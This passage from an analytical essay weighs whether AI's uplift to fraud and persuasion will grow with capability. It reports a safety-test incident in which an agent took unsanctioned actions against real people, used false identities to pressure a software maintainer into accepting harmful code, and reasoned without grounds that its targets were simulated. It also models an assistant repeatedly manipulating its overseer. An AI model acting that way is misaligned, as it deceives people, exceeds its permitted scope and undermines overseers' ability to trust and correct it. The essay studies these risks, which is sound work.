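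Neither figure comes from fraud. METR's tasks are mostly programming, and 34 hours of failed effort suggests persistence rather than ability. But a scam conversation is probably easier to sustain than a long programming job, because each message is short and the victim's reply suggests what to write next. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, a model from early 2025 already kept up friendly conversations for a week.

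Fraudsters can also use agents that are too unreliable for a law firm, such as one that fails half the time. If each conversation costs a scammer 20 cents, a 50% failure rate raises the cost per completed conversation to 40 cents, which is still a fiftieth of the $20 that human labour cost in the earlier example.

Two findings from the scam compounds are therefore unlikely to last, because they describe the prices and models of 2024 and 2025. One is that forced labour costs less than AI, and the other is that no operation had fully automated the weeks of trust-building. The limit on how much operations gain from AI should last longer, since a division can't grow faster than the people who do the work AI can't yet do. But that work will also shrink as agents improve.

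### Skill at persuading

Larger models persuade somewhat better, but size has mattered less than training. The best evidence comes from 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose newest models date from that spring. When they gave models of different sizes the same further training, ten times as much computing power added about 1.8 points to the effect on opinions. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the same increase added 0.3 points, with a margin of error from −1.2 to 1.9. A version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), both thought to be considerably larger. The researchers projected that a hundredfold increase in computing power over the leading models of the time would add about 3.2 points.

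Newer models allow a rough check on that projection. The systems in the 2026 contest with expert persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points. Opus 4.6 was released just over ten months after the GPT-4o version that scored 11.8. At METR's rate of doubling every seven months, the length of tasks that agents can complete would have almost tripled in that time.

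Persuasiveness clearly didn't triple, though the two studies used different issues. The newer systems also had an advantage because the researchers told all of them to rely on facts, which was the best strategy of 2025. The scale limits the measurable effect too, since a participant who starts at 60 out of 100 can't move up by more than 40 points, however good the argument.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that the newest models of late 2025 were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that some models were more persuasive than others. Chen and colleagues had earlier found chatbots and videos about equally persuasive when participants had to watch the videos. This suggests that models have become somewhat more persuasive, although differences in the issues or advertisements tested could also explain the change.

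Studies that use an AI model as the audience have mixed results on whether larger models are more persuasive. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were significantly better at persuading a small Llama model. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) compared four models from the Qwen family and found that a persuader with nearly eight times as many parameters did only slightly better, or in some cases slightly worse. The size of the listener mattered more. The largest listener hardly changed its view whichever model argued with it, while the second largest changed its view the most. Listener size has no human equivalent, and people have their own reasons to refuse, so neither result is much evidence about how people would respond.

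Training aimed at persuasion could produce faster gains, but the known methods have helped weak models most. Choosing the best of several draft replies made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, but added only about 0.6 points on average to models that companies had already trained extensively. Training open models to copy the most successful conversations produced no measurable gain. So far these methods have done more to help cheap models catch up than to make the best models more persuasive. That makes fraud a greater concern, since criminals can run a small model privately, but it doesn't bring AI closer to OpenAI's old Critical level.

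Google's own tests do not rule out a larger improvement. Google reported no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than earlier models. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) note that the odds of one kind of belief change had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that the error bars covered almost the whole chart. They think the newer model probably is more effective. Their view fits the average result, but the test was too imprecise to establish or rule out a doubling.

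All these results come from arguments about policies, beliefs or simulated choices. Picking a believable pretext is a different skill, and the evidence about it is less likely to hold for more capable systems. The human expert in Braunschweig beat only small models, and a stronger model could match the expert without being much more persuasive in general.

### Accounts, payments and other practical steps

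A more capable agent can do more of the practical work of fraud, such as setting up a dating profile, keeping track of 300 conversations and preparing a fake invoice. Other steps, such as releasing a transfer or converting cryptocurrency into pounds, require the consent of a bank or exchange. Greater capability helps with those steps only if it helps the criminal obtain that consent.

A fixed rule, such as a one-day hold on large transfers, is harder to get around by persuasion than one that staff can waive. If a clerk can waive the hold, the fraudster, or the victim he has convinced, can try to talk the clerk into it. Findings about fixed rules should therefore hold better for more capable systems than findings about staff discretion, provided that institutions keep the rules when customers complain.

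The capacity model also implies that gains from better persuasion taper off. The first gang in the earlier example could earn five times as much before it reached its cash-out limit, and after that more persuasive AI would earn it nothing more. But the limit can rise, as the growth of cryptocurrency laundering showed, so it can restrain a gang in a given month and still do little to restrain the industry over five years.

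People who use AI to change votes or beliefs don't have to launder money, as fraudsters do, but they still have to reach their audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that platforms already control who can contact their users, and predicts that they will tighten those controls as AI improves. A company whose chatbot people already use every day doesn't face that obstacle.

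### The target's resistance

More capable AI doesn't give people more time to listen. Limited attention and existing attitudes have long held back lasting changes of opinion, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that AI does not obviously remove either. Online, how often people see a message also varies far more than how persuasive it is each time they see it. A system with ordinary persuasive skill that someone talks to every day may therefore influence them more than a highly skilled one they talk to once.

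People resisted persuasion within a conversation less than many would expect. Among participants in the 2026 contest who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

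Most of the resistance to persuasion appeared after the conversations ended. The effects of both AI and human persuaders on opinions largely faded within months, and about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. If people drift back because their friends, habits and newspapers stay the same, a more capable persuader's effects will fade too unless it can keep talking to them. This fading protects someone voting in March from a conversation the previous October, but not someone who has already signed a contract.

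### Is the measured uplift a floor or a guide?

People who accept all this evidence can still draw opposite conclusions from it. They can treat the uplift observed so far as the minimum to expect, or as a guide to future uplift.

These findings may be a lower bound on the risk from more capable systems. None of the four experiments comparing AI with human deceivers used a model newer than early 2025, and the interviews in the scam compounds ended that year. Criminals may also take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, as many legitimate businesses do. They won't have to wait long for stronger models that no company supervises. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through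 most of 2025. The most successful deceptions may also be missing from the evidence because nobody noticed them.

The best reply is that scam workers, the criminals who matter most here, relied on ChatGPT, an up-to-date commercial product, rather than old models. Slow adoption explains why automation is rare, but it doesn't explain why a tool in daily use has had no clear effect on the trend in losses.

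Investigators can measure AI's uplift even if some victims never realize they were deceived, as long as AI's victims are as likely to find out as the old method's. Suppose the old method deceives 100 people and AI deceives 180. If half of each group find out, investigators count 50 and 90, and the ratio is still 1.8. If only a third of AI's victims find out, the counts are 50 and 60, and the uplift looks like 1.2. Such a difference in discovery rates is plausible for manipulation that takes no money, but less so for theft, where victims can notice a missing payment.

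The case for treating current findings as a guide to more capable systems rests on people and institutions. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that humans are much less gullible than most of us suppose. He reasons that communication could not have survived in our species if it had regularly harmed listeners, so people evolved epistemic vigilance, the habit of checking claims and their sources, including whether the speaker's interests match their own. When these checks give them no reason to accept a claim, they tend to keep their old view. On Mercier's reading of the history of propaganda and political campaigning, mass persuasion mostly works when it matches what people were already inclined to accept, and mostly fails when it requires them to act against their interests.

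On this view, the effects in the fraud record are small because people usually refuse when someone tries to get them to harm themselves, and they will refuse a more eloquent machine too. Banks, mail providers and police also limit the effects, because they respond to each improvement in deception once it causes losses.

Mercier's argument is stronger about crowds than about the checks listeners use to judge what they hear. Listeners can weigh a claim against what they know only if they know something about the subject and have time to think. Participants in the 2026 contest, who faced a rapid stream of claims, could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. Listeners also have a harder time judging a speaker's interests when the speaker is a helpful assistant and they can't see its owner's interests. People evolved to be suspicious of strangers who want something, but they may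 not feel that suspicion toward a machine that has never asked them for anything.

Mercier's argument that people generally refuse to act against their interests allows for exceptions, and a scammer can make money from those exceptions even if they are only one person in 1,000. And institutions can respond only to harm they know about, so they will miss voters who were misled without noticing and have nothing to report.

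Records of scam attempts, rather than losses, could help show whether today's uplift from AI is a floor for more capable systems or a guide to their effect. Scam workers have used ChatGPT, and OpenAI replaces its models on known dates. If police seized a scam compound's contact lists and payment records, researchers could compare the share of contacts who paid before and after each change. If today's uplift is a floor, that share should rise as the models improve. If it is a guide, the share should stay flat, or rise briefly and then fall back as targets and banks adapt.

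If one contact in 1,000 pays, the comparison would need about 78,000 contacts on each side of the change to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 in 1,000. It would also need to cover several such changes, because any one of them might coincide with something else that affects payments, such as a new bank rule. To look for deception that victims haven't noticed, investigators could trace payments to known scam accounts and ask a random sample of the senders whether they realised they had been defrauded. If people persuaded by AI were less likely to know than other victims, complaint statistics would understate how much AI helps scammers.

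Until someone has such data, the better inference depends on the finding. Current findings about labour are better treated as a floor, because costs are falling and the tools for automation exist. For skill in a single conversation, the slow trend in the experiments favours treating current findings as a guide. There is little evidence for either inference when the persuader talks to the same person for months.

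### An AI that manipulates for ends of its own

Fraud least resembles the threat model in which an AI system manipulates people for its own ends. Such a system may need to influence only one decision by one person, who may have relied on it for a year.

The nearest real case came from a safety test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 exercise in which agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. In ten of 122 runs across seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious episode, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, to approve the code. The maintainer refused.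 AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it was not pursuing its own goals. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the agent had wrongly concluded that the project belonged to the network it was supposed to attack. Anthropic called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in any internal evaluation, and said the model stayed on its assigned task throughout. AISI also describes the deception as a by-product of the task.

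The agent's motive makes little difference to the person it pressures. An agent that deceives a stranger to finish a legitimate assignment could, in principle, deceive its supervisor for the same reason if the supervisor's refusal kept it from finishing. The incident therefore makes one part of this threat model more believable, that a system would be willing to manipulate people without being told to, and suggests that it may not need strange goals to do so.

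The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't say when the agent understood it was dealing with the real world. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) treats the incident partly as a failure of *alignment*, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given.

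Later experiments suggest that the behaviour was repeatable but not an inevitable result of capability. Anthropic restarted the episode many times from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae reports that when Anthropic edited Mythos 5's notes beforehand to warn that real people could be harmed, the rate fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the targets were real.

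AISI's replications had a worse result than Anthropic's replays. Clarifying that the target was a real person outside the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express (*UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). AISI and Anthropic may have given their warnings at different stages, and the timing made a large difference in Anthropic's replays. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

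Mythos 5 produced such self-serving reasoning more often than Anthropic's less capable models, so greater capability alone doesn't fix the problem and could make it worse. The comparison covers only a few models, which also differ in training, so it can't show whether capability caused the difference. The finding also matters for oversight, because overseers rely partly on a model's stated reasons to find out what it is doing. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but outsiders can't check this from the test.

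Training clearly affects whether a model will try to persuade people of harmful things, and models of the same generation can differ widely. Kowal and colleagues asked models to attempt such persuasion and recorded whether they tried. On topics such as terrorism and violence, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro tried almost every time. On conspiracies and on undermining human control of AI, the GPT and Claude models refused only 15% to 20% of the time, up from about zero. These tests don't measure what a system would do unprompted.

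The July incident provides only one case for judging skill, and the target refused. A volunteer has good reason to be suspicious of code from unfamiliar accounts, and reviewing such code is routine. The refusal therefore supports the fraud finding that a procedure can stop a persuasive message. But AISI noted that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. An engineer has less reason to be vigilant when a proposal comes from the assistant he works with every day.

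A trusted assistant that tries to manipulate its overseer can lose its position if it fails, whereas a scammer who is rebuffed can try someone else. Suppose an assistant presses its overseer for something improper 50 times a year, with a 2% chance of success each time. If refusals have no consequences, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt also carries a 5% chance that the overseer recognises it and withdraws the system, the chance of success falls to about 28%. The figures are invented and the calculation assumes independent attempts, but the example shows why it matters that staff report a suspicious request instead of just declining it. Most people who receive a phishing email delete it and tell nobody, and if staff did the same here, the assistant could keep trying.

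*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) asked eight experts to rank the risk of five scenarios in which AI persuades people to weaken their control over it. Nearly every scenario received every rank, from most to least risky.

Their disagreement is understandable, because the experiments on persuasion mostly paired people with a stranger, human or AI, for a few minutes or at most a week. An assistant that has given an engineer good advice 400 times deserves some of his trust, and he would be foolish to ignore that record when judging its next recommendation. But nobody has measured how much less carefully people read recommendations from an assistant with such a record.
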